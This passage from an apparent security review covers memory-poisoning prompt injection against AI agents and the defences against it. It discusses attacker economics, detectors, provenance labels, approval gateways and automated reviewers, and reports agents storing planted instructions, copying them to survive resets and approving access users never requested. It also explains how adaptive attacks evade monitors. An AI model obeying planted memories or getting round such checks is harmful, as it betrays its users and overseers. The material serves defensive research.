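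*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of the same problem. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* says that attacking victims individually pays only when value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. Most people are therefore not worth the trouble, which helps explain why so many escape harm despite poor security.

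AI agents weaken parts of this argument. A model like the one in PISmith can write a different injection for each target without human work, so some tailored attacks can be run at scale. An injected agent can also report what tools and data it has, so an attacker can target everyone first and pick out the valuable victims afterwards. Some agents can make payments themselves, but the attacker still needs an account that can receive and keep stolen money.

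Herley's argument also covers only attackers who want money. A spy who wants a firm's correspondence succeeds once the agent sends it. Similarly, the companies that asked assistants to remember them as trusted sources would profit directly from a recommendation, without having to resell anything.

### What exposure costs the attacker

Scalable attacks are hard to hide. Herley notes that an attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals. When the targets are agents, a single report of a strange email from a careful user may be enough for a developer to block the attack everywhere. In the first row of the worked example, the attacker needs to send about 11,100 emails to recover the development cost. If one recipient in 5,000 reports the attack and the developer responds quickly, the attack will probably be blocked before then.

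An attacker can avoid this problem in a one-off theft by sending every email at once, because the money comes in immediately. With a foothold the money comes in gradually, so a later fix can still prevent most of the earnings. Suppose the chance of removal is 0.01 per session and the developer disables every copy of the foothold after 20 sessions. The expected number of activations then falls from 5 to 0.91, and the attacker would have done slightly better by stealing one invoice from each victim at the start.

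The developer may not have to find the planted memories to stop an attacker from profiting from them. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware only blocked the route for sending out stolen text. After a fix like that, planted memories can remain in thousands of accounts and earn the attacker nothing.

A stored instruction is also evidence of the attack. It may contain the address to which the agent was sending data, and an investigator who finds that address in one account can search for it in others. The email used in a one-off theft can leave evidence too, but an attacker who relies on lasting access has to leave the instruction where the user can find it.

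Herley suggests using decoys, such as fake bank accounts that look worth attacking but waste the attacker's effort. A company could also run decoy agents with invented invoices and no real customers. If half of the agents an attacker compromised were decoys, each email would be worth half as much to the attacker, and every decoy could also raise an alarm.

### When the advantage passes to the defender

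The return on each attempt is a product of several factors, so the defender can make the attack unprofitable by reducing any one of them far enough. In the worked example, reducing the average dwell time to below ten sessions would be enough. Reducing the chance of activation from 5 per cent to below 0.5 per cent would also be enough, even if the foothold lasted 100 sessions.

This advantage shrinks as delivery becomes cheaper, and a poisoned web page is close to free to deliver. If delivery were free, even the five-session foothold in the last row of the table would cover the development cost after 200,000 targets. Short dwell times would then increase the number of victims the attacker needs, but wouldn't make each attempt a loss. The defender would have to expose the attack before it reached that many agents, and make its replacement expensive to develop.

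A reset may also miss a planted instruction if the agent has copied it into other memories or into its own code, as happened in several of the tests. If the agent is reset every 20 sessions and each reset has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the average dwell time rises from 10 to 30 sessions. The defender would need to reset the agent three times as often to bring the average back to 10.

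When each activation is worth a lot to the attacker, the defender can't realistically reset the agent often enough. Suppose each activation is worth $100 instead of $1. A foothold still costs 50 cents to plant but now earns an average of $5 per session, so k falls to a tenth of a session. The defender would have to reset the agent five times per session. For an agent that handles large payments, the defender therefore has to make planting much less likely or prevent the agent from completing a payment based on a planted instruction.

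## Which designs keep untrusted content out of trusted memory?

No published design has kept attackers' text out of memory in every test, but some make planting much harder and others limit what a planted memory can do. Developers can add defences when the agent saves text, while the text is in storage, or when the agent retrieves it and tries to act on it. Defences that act when text is saved are easy to add and cut planting to almost nothing on some models, but most of them rely on a model to detect the attack. Other designs record where each memory came from and stop outside text from authorising an email or a payment. These depend less on a model's judgement, but researchers have tested them only on a small scale.

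### Telling the model what not to save

The easiest defence to add is an extra instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on models with their own memory tool. The first was a plain rule in the system prompt against forming memories in response to requests in outside content. The second was an optimised rule produced by GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrote the instruction to address attacks that got through. The third, called marking or spotlighting, put tags around outside content and added a reminder not to form memories from anything inside them. The fourth combined marking with the plain rule.

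The researchers attacked each defence twice, first with their standard template and then with an adaptive one. They produced the adaptive template using the same search procedure, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the percentage of false behaviour memories that each model stored, with the standard attack first and the adaptive second. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in 64 to nearly 100 per cent of cases.

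| Model | Plain rule | Optimised rule | Marking | Marking and plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
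| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

With the optimised rule, the standard attack succeeded no more than 6.2 per cent of the time on any model. The adaptive attack raised the rate on Kimi to 64.6 per cent. When the planted memories were meant to make an agent misuse its tools, the rate on Kimi rose from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent, while the rates on the other models stayed at 7 per cent or below.

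Marking worked on Kimi but did little for DeepSeek, where the optimised rule worked better. Marking also failed on GPT-5.4 but worked on GPT-5.5. A developer who changes models therefore has to retest the defence, even if the new model is from the same family.

The adaptive template sometimes did worse than the standard one. On Sonnet with the plain rule, for example, it succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 21.0 per cent for the standard template. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard template, so the higher number in each cell is the better guide to the risk. The zeros for Sonnet and Gemini come from tests of only these two templates.

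With the two rules in place, models still saved memories when users asked directly, which was the only aspect of usefulness the researchers checked. But people also want an assistant to notice and remember a new deadline in an email without being told. An instruction never to form memories from marked content prevents this if the model follows it.

For agents with an external memory manager, a developer would have to give the manager its own rule and mark the text it receives. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test these defences on external managers.

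### Do ordinary injection detectors cover memory?

A document scanner checks text for attacks before the agent reads it. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tried, built on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the planted passage. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Given one poisoned and one clean document, the better probes ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious over 95 per cent of the time. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because hosted services do not expose that activity.

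Those attacks all included an instruction to save something, which a detector can look for. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection detectors on a wider range of attacks and concluded that such defences fail to cover memory poisoning. They distinguished attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, from those that look like ordinary facts or records of past work.

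| Detector | Attacks with recognisable signs caught (%) | Plausible-looking attacks caught (%) | False alarms on harmless text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |

PromptArmor here is a published method that asks a large language model to look for injections, not the company behind *FrontierBreach*. It caught about two-thirds of the attacks overall. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered that share slightly, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness is structural. That explanation fits CommandSans poorly, because retraining raised the share of attacks it caught from 52 to 61 per cent and cut its false alarms from 45 to 8.7 per cent.

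Torres and colleagues found a similar divide with PromptArmor. Running on GPT-5.4-mini, it caught 85 per cent of their messages that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught none of the messages.

Ordinary injection defences therefore give memory some protection. Detectors catch many commands but far fewer plausible falsehoods. Marking, another ordinary defence, kept planting below 5 per cent on four of the six models Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

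Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand is hostile, PromptArmor's rates imply about 15 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Neither detector study used attacks written to evade the detectors. Wang and colleagues report that their MemPoison attack, which disguises a trigger phrase as a name, still worked when a filter removed unusual-looking text or another model paraphrased the input.

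### Storing facts but not instructions

Another approach is to judge the proposed memory instead of the document. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which checks each entry before storage under one of three policies. The loosest asks a language model only whether the entry will be useful. The middle policy has the model give four scores, which ordinary code then combines:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

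Here, u measures how useful the entry seems, and r measures how reliable it seems. The type score t is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score o ranges from 1 for the user's own statement to 0.2 for an untrusted email, with a client's email at 0.5. AM-Sentry stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An instruction in an untrusted email gets a V of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. A workflow from the same email gets 0.56 and a direct instruction from a client gets 0.5, so both pass that test. A false new address for a colleague also passes, with only 0.08. Sending mail to a false address is one of the attacks the researchers were trying to stop, so a rule that admits facts and excludes instructions misses some of the false facts that are most useful to an attacker.

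The strictest policy rejects any entry that seems to carry a high risk of changing the agent's behaviour. The remaining entries go through six other checks. A second model then looks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first model.

The loosest policy admitted between about 80 and nearly 100 per cent of the poisoned entries on the three stronger models. The middle policy still admitted at least 70 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest admitted an average of 15 per cent on the stronger models but 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. A cheap model used as the judge may therefore give very little protection.

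### Asking the user, or refusing to save

A harness could show the user each proposed memory with its source and save it only after approval. The harness, rather than the model, must handle that approval, because in the Gemini attack the model treated a "yes" typed for another purpose as permission to save. A confirmation window that displays the exact text to be saved would prevent this.

Asking users to approve each memory would still rely on them spotting a planted one, which none of these tests measured. A planted memory such as "send a copy of each invoice to the accounts archive" looks like a normal preference. An assistant that saves many memories would also ask for approval often, and users might begin to approve memories without reading them.

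A harness can block all memory writes once a session has read outside content. This ban doesn't depend on judging the content, so an attacker gains nothing from better wording. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system called RTW-A that includes an ordering rule of this kind and also counts reading an already contaminated file as exposure. A ban would also have to cover automatic summaries, because the Bedrock attack entered memory after the conversation had ended.

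An email assistant would learn almost nothing under this design, because it reads outside text in nearly every session. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same problem with giving everything from a session its least trusted label. This method misses no untrusted content, but a single web excerpt makes most of that session's memory unavailable.

### Why summaries lose their labels

The alternative is to label each memory separately. A harness can do this reliably when it stores a document whole, because the document has a known source. Labelling is much harder when a model writes the memory.

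If the model condenses the user's request, a supplier's email and two older notes from its context into one new note, the new text carries no record of which source led to which words. The harness may therefore list only the agent as the source, as with the help-desk agent's note about Bob. Merging two entries causes the same problem, because one label has to stand for both.

Digital signatures alone do not keep untrusted content out of trusted memory, because they verify who wrote an entry but not what the writer had read. Ouyang and Hou tested an agent that summarised an outside company's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. The summary had a valid signature from a trusted writer, so a defence based only on signatures let the agent send the attacker's email.

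Their system, MemLineage, keeps a record of the entries that were in the context when the model wrote each new one. It calls these entries parents and works out the new label from theirs:

trust(c) = max over parents p of [trust(p) if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0]

The scale runs from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content, so the maximum is the score of the least trusted parent. The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how much parent p influenced the new entry c. The threshold τ sets how much influence a parent needs to count.

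If the threshold τ is 0.3 and the supplier's email has a weight of 0.5, the note gets the label 3. At a weight of 0.2, the email no longer counts and the note becomes trusted. Repeated summarising can also remove the warning. If the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent each time, it is about 0.22 after four reductions, which is below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes the defence weaker.

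In their main tests, Ouyang and Hou gave every parent a weight of 1, which avoids this loss but also marks a note as untrusted whenever outside text was merely present. *AgentKernel* accepts some risk of missed labels to keep memory usable, and separately limits what the agent can do in case a label is wrong.

### Screening what the agent retrieves

With trustworthy labels, a harness can rank memories by source as well as relevance. For example, it could multiply each entry's similarity to the request by a trust weight. A planted preference with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.3 would score 0.27, below the 0.5 scored by the user's own note with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Better wording could not raise the planted entry's score above 0.3.

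A search that returns five results might still include the planted entry if the memory contains few better matches. Keeping outside material in a separate store would prevent that, but would require a second search whenever the user needs something from an old email. Dash and colleagues recommend demoting or quarantining entries from untrusted sources but did not test either.

AM-Sentry uses a language model for this second check. Its retrieval screen removes entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With the strictest storage policy, this screen kept the average success rate of the whole attack below 12 per cent on the three stronger models and at about 20 per cent on Llama. Without AM-Sentry, about 60 per cent of planted memories changed the assistant's behaviour.

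To measure the effect on performance, Torres and colleagues asked the assistants to recall facts and carry out tasks from a simulated working week, including facts that had changed during the week. With the memory system A-MEM, the stricter settings typically lowered the score for how well answers matched the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistants chose tools about as accurately as before. Llama did worse because it also blocked legitimate memories. Each write and retrieval also needs extra model calls.

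This tradeoff looks good, but the attackers did not know about the defence. Torres and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work and say they chose the scoring weights by intuition.

Other tests give less reason to trust screening. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, found that two retrieval filters processed the planted text but failed to detect it. Memory Sandbox did work, by stopping the agent from recalling memories, although Leong notes that attackers can bypass it. When Ouyang and Hou imitated that approach, it blocked all three of their attacks but also all four of their ordinary tasks.

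Gao and colleagues studied memories that become harmful only later. They found that checks made when a memory was saved mainly caught openly harmful entries, while checks at retrieval caught some entries that were harmful only in combination. They also found that no single type of defence covered every stage.

### Watching the agent's actions

A monitor can look for suspicious behaviour, such as reading a memory and then sending a message, instead of checking the stored text. Leong reports that this sequence also appeared in 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless cases, depending on the model. For example, an assistant that looks up a customer's address before writing to them makes the same two calls as one that leaks data.

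A better monitor needs information about what led up to the action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor a separate security record that the agent never sees. After each step, a small model updates the record with the user's intent and any warning signs. The same model then uses the record to approve or reject the agent's next action.

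ShadowMem cut the success rate of injections spread over several steps from more than 90 per cent to zero on three models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. The researchers also ran adaptive attacks, in which a hostile user knew the design and tried to mislead the system. The success rate rose from 8.3 to 12.5 per cent, and to 25 per cent when a stronger attacking agent could also read the security record and the reasons for each rejection. The reported rates all fit a test of 24 attacks, so these three probably represent two, three and six successes.

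Despite its name, ShadowMem does not protect long-term memory, and the paper excludes memory poisoning from its scope. The security record starts empty with each task. If an email planted an invoice preference last month, the monitor can read the stored preference today but has no record of the email. The successful adaptive attacks gave the monitor a false explanation that nothing in the current task could contradict, and a planted memory could supply a similar one.

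### Data that cannot authorise an action

Information-flow control tracks data as the agent uses it and prevents data from untrusted sources from controlling certain decisions, even if the text doesn't look malicious. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the reason for this approach, which is that harm can come from influence as well as from content.

One influential version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's supplier invoices. One model receives only that request and writes a short program to fetch the invoices, extract the details and make the payments. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and extracts the details. An interpreter runs the program and tracks each value's source. Hidden text in an invoice might change an amount, but it cannot add a step to the program, and a policy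 can block payment to an account number that came from an email.

According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), this protection requires the program to use a limited form of Python, without recursion or functions of its own. The same paper notes that the source labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. If the agent saves that summary, the next session begins without the labels. And if the harness gives the planning model stored memories together with the user's request, the design treats a planted preference among them as trusted input.

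Several systems from 2026, designed separately from CaMeL, carry labels from one session to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which saves its tracking information with the memory and reloads it later. In the paper's example, an agent stores a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later, and NeuroTaint can still connect the two. Ouyang and Hou point out that NeuroTaint does not protect its labels cryptographically, so someone able to write to the store could change them. MemLineage includes the label in each entry's signature. *PerMIT* (2026) provides machine-checked theorems about the integrity of persistent memory.

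MemLineage also checks labels before sensitive actions. A policy lists which sources the agent may use for each detail of an action, so it can take a payment's recipient from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside note. The agent can still read the note and answer questions about it. In a test of 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the agent completed nine with this method, which blocked every value the attacker had supplied, and none under a blanket ban on sensitive actions whenever untrusted text was present.

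The evidence that MemLineage stops attacks is thin. In its main test, none of the three types of attack succeeded, but the test was scripted and did not use a live model. In a live test across two sessions, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in five of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16 per cent.

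The researchers also tried six banking tasks with an agent they had deliberately made too trusting. The attack worked in all six without MemLineage and in none with it. When MemLineage only refused the payment, the agent finished the user's task in two of the six. When it replaced the attacker's details with trusted ones, the agent finished four. But the researchers supplied those trusted details themselves, and a real product would have to get them from a source such as the bank's invoice records.

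Ouyang and Hou tried three adaptive attacks, again in the scripted test. One left the untrusted parent out of the record, another reduced the parent's apparent influence, and the third summarized the text repeatedly. All three succeeded at the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but one of those settings refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent. It therefore also blocks a reminder the user wrote directly, unless the user confirms it again.

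Labels offer less protection when the attacker wants to influence the agent's advice. A recommendation is not a sensitive action under MemLineage's definition, so the agent may still use an untrusted memory when it suggests a supplier.

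## How can permissions be made hard for an attacker to change?

Permissions are hard for an attacker to change if no text the agent reads can expand what it is allowed to do. Developers can work towards this by storing settings where the agent cannot edit them, having the operating system enforce limits, and taking approvals through a channel the agent does not control. Claude Code, Codex and VS Code now do some of this by default, but each leaves gaps.

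Even when the harness enforces the rules, an agent can get around them if it can edit the file that lists them. Copilot, Amp and Kiro had this flaw.

### Settings the agent cannot write to

Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths, which are files and folders that need extra permission to change. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they include Claude Code's own settings folder, its list of tool servers, VS Code's settings folder and the scripts that run when a command line opens. The mode the user has chosen determines what happens when the agent tries to change one.

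| Mode | A write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits | The user decides |
| Auto mode | A second model decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Claude Code allows it |

Saved rules cannot approve these writes in advance, so an attacker could not use one overly broad rule to rewrite the others. A project's settings file also cannot start a session in bypass mode, which stops a stranger's project from switching off the prompts. But the prompt for editing Claude Code's settings lets the user allow such edits for the rest of the session.

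VS Code asks for approval before its agent edits sensitive files. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this check may not catch changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval can bypass it.

An operating-system sandbox closes much of that gap. It limits a program and everything the program starts, whatever command the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's own computer can by default write in the project but have no network access. Within the project, Codex's settings folder and the folder that holds the version history are read-only. If an injection led the model to try to add an approved command or a hook there, the operating system would block the write.

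A sandbox protects only against the processes inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the programs they start but not the built-in file-reading tool, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. VS Code's sandbox also does not cover every tool.

The protected lists in Codex and Claude Code mainly cover each product's own settings and not the other's folder, so the lists alone do not close the gap that Kaplan exploited. They also omit CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md in a project's main folder, so they make it harder to change a trust list but do much less to prevent planted memories.

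### Settings an organisation controls

A company can make its rules override anything a user or project sets. In Claude Code, an administrator can install a settings file in a system folder and make the agent ignore every permission rule from users and projects. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that lower-level settings can then only make certain restrictions stricter. Adding an approved command to a project's settings then has no effect, whether the edit comes from an attacker, a colleague or ordinary malware.

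Codex has a similar system. An administrator can make it skip all hooks except the company's own, which would disable hooks like those that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware planted in other agents. The administrator can also list the permitted tool servers. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex then starts a server only if both its name and its command or web address match an approved entry. This blocks new servers, but the check would not detect that someone had replaced the program that an approved command runs.

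In both systems, the rules can fail to reach the agent. Claude Code sessions hosted by Anthropic do not read a settings file on the developer's computer, so the company must deliver the rules for these sessions through Anthropic's servers. If Codex has no valid saved copy of its cloud-managed rules and cannot download them, it runs without them. A company can avoid depending on that download by also installing the rules on each machine.

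### Approvals the agent cannot supply

An approval step offers no protection if the agent can give the approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents on consent pages, where a user grants an application access to an account. Injected text made Claude Haiku 4.5 approve access the user had not requested in all 30 undefended runs. Asking the agent to review the details before approving made no difference. A gate outside the agent stopped the attack in all 30 runs and still let authorised requests through.

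Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for a meaningful approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must apply to exactly the action that runs. Their design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), uses a gateway on a separate machine:

1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants to take. It gets back only a reference number, id.
2. The gateway writes the action in a standard form, Δ, and computes h = H(Δ). H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does.
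3. The gateway shows Δ on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs c = H(h, id, n, g), where n is a number used only once and g is the fingerprint of any wider permission granted at the same time.
4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the copy of Δ it stored. If the agent sends back a different action, nothing runs.

If the user of the billing agent approves adding a supplier's address to the list of permitted recipients, the agent cannot then substitute the attacker's address, because the fingerprint would no longer match. Cursor's fix for MCPoison, the swapped tool server attack, works the same way.

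Other limits stop approvals from staying valid for too long. If an approval covers only one task, an attacker cannot use it in a later session, and an expiry time removes permissions the user has forgotten. ASU can also grant permission for similar actions, but the user must approve which details may vary and within what bounds, how many times the permission can be used, and when it expires.

Many products still offer much looser approvals. In VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a user can approve an exact command, every command that starts the same way, or all commands. The approval can last for a session, for a project or indefinitely.

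Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten frameworks for building agents. In eight of them, they could check whether the action that ran was the one that had been approved. Three passed, one failed only if someone could alter the stored session, and four could run a different action from the one approved. In five frameworks, restoring an earlier state let one approval take effect twice. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

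In scripted tests, ASU stopped every attempt to swap an action, reuse an approval or stretch a limited permission, whereas these attacks always succeeded when approvals were not tied to an action. But flooding the approver with requests still worked 45 to 60 per cent of the time against a simulated person. Moving the approval to a phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the same computer, although the window would not protect a user whose whole computer was compromised.

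### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

Approving each action takes time, so another approach is to settle the permissions at the start of a task. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which does this for coding agents that divide work among sub-agents.

CapScope issues permissions as capabilities. A capability Cap[e, φ] combines a type of action, e, with a test, φ, of its details. The type is reading, writing or running a command. The test might require a file to be in a certain folder or a command to begin with certain words. If a tool t has action type eff(t) and the model calls it with details a, the capability covers the call when

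eff(t) = e and φ(a) is true.

Before the agent opens any files, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the task's ceiling, D. When the main agent delegates work, it requests a set of capabilities, C′, for the sub-agent. CapScope grants only

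C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

where c′ ⪯ c means that c′ allows nothing beyond what c allows. The harness stores the result outside the model's context and checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. For commands joined together, it checks each part.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program's login system. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains an attacker's instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The sub-agent running the tests may follow the instruction, but it has no write permission, so the change fails. A single policy for the whole task could not stop this, because it would have to allow the source code edits that the task requires.

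Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs using the model qwen3.5-flash. They tried the injection in five places: a README file, AGENTS.md, a skill, a comment in the source code and the output of a test. The injected action was to run a program in the project or write to one of its files, which looked plausible but was unnecessary for the repair. They ran each combination of repair and place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in all.

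| Permissions | Attack carried out (of 75 runs) | Repair completed (of 75) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 |
| One fixed policy against familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The fixed policy barely helped because the injected actions were ordinary and it did not forbid them. With CapScope, the model still attempted the attack in 34 runs, but the harness blocked all but three, which all began in AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent may receive wider permissions than it needs, and injected text can influence which permissions the main agent requests. In either case, the action must still fall within the task's ceiling.

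CapScope's permissions last for one session and do not accumulate, so the attacker has no lasting list to add to. An agent with permission to edit source code could still insert hostile code, which a permitted test command could later run. CapScope also does not prevent data theft, since some search commands can look outside the permitted folders and an agent can combine a permitted read with a permitted write.

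The evidence is promising but narrow. The model that predicts the permissions reads file names, but the study did not test file names that contain an injection. The study also does not appear to have adapted its attacks to CapScope, and none specifically targeted a permission setting or a memory store.

### People who approve too easily

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe commands, so that figure does not show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

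The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing people with its own automated reviewer. But other research supports the result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not.

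Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Fatigue is a particular problem for trust lists because users who tire of permission prompts can stop them by adding to the list. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. An attacker may then find the permission they need already in place.

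### Models that approve instead

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second model, a classifier. Auto mode is now the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, so on those plans the classifier usually determines whether Claude Code may change its own settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's permission settings among the actions the classifier should block.

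The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it missed 17 per cent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. None of these figures measures how well the classifier protects settings from an attacker. Auto mode did far worse in Rehberger's targeted test than in the test Anthropic commissioned.

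An automated reviewer can be misled by the same text that misled the agent. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding tool results from the classifier it uses as a reviewer, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, so an instruction planted there could reach both it and the agent.

The description a reviewer sees can greatly affect whether it catches an attack. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98 per cent when the gateway produced the description from the action itself. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test.

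Codex has an optional automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that takes the user's place in approving actions at the sandbox boundary. It checks whether an action would lastingly weaken security, among other dangers, and the action does not run if the review fails. But according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees only requests to cross a boundary. An edit to an ordinary instruction file inside the project therefore goes unreviewed.

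A model can be useful for reviewing everyday commands, especially compared with a tired person. It is a weaker safeguard for the settings, because one mistake there could affect every later session. A user who wants stricter protection can choose Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, which refuses changes to protected paths without using the classifier.

### What stricter permissions cost

An agent that needs a person's approval overnight may do nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review, although people who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive.

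Fixed permissions also have drawbacks. CapScope's average run took more than twice as long as an unrestricted one, partly because the model often kept retrying blocked actions. In two of the 75 runs, the repair failed because the initial prediction had left out a permission it needed. Such omissions would probably be more common in larger projects. Sandboxes also need adjusting whenever the agent needs a new tool or network connection.

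A developer can limit these drawbacks by requiring human approval only for changes to the settings and letting a sandbox or an automated reviewer handle routine commands. Such changes should be much rarer than commands, so the user would see fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. An agent working overnight could continue with its existing permissions and wait until morning to request wider ones.

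## How is a foothold found and removed?

Defenders can look for a foothold by reading the agent's stored memories, scanning them with software, or checking settings files for changes. After an agent has done something harmful, they can try to trace the action back to a stored entry. None of these methods reliably finds an entry that looks like an ordinary preference. Removal works well when defenders know which entry is bad and the agent has not copied it. Otherwise they risk leaving some of the attacker's text in place or deleting useful memories.

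### Why footholds go unnoticed

A planted memory can cause harm long after the injection, as in Schneider's example of an injection in February that causes harm in April. If the agent has spent that time summarising email without recording sources, an investigator may never learn which message planted the instruction. In the harmful session, the user makes an ordinary request and the agent acts on its own memory. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that AI incidents often look like normal network traffic and trigger no conventional alarm.

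The company may also blame the wrong component. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm whose agents put customer numbers in reports to the board. The firm retrains the model, but the numbers return because a planted document in the agents' shared store presents them as a compliance requirement. The researchers applied an existing attribution method to 64 failures caused by such documents, and it attributed all 64 to the model.

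Logs often don't help find a foothold, because many harnesses record only the tools that the model calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that looks for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. With GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent looked up the memory with a tool, but none of the 57 in which the harness added the memory to the context. A developer can fix this by also logging the harness's own retrievals.

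### Reading and scanning what the agent has stored

The simplest check is for users to read their saved memories, though it is unknown how often they would recognise a planted one. Gemini shows a short message when it saves a memory, but users rarely notice it, according to Schneider.

Agents review their own files inconsistently. In the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, the GPT models that usually deleted the private-key instruction still had the flawed-package instruction in their memory files at the end of every sequence, as did the Claude models.

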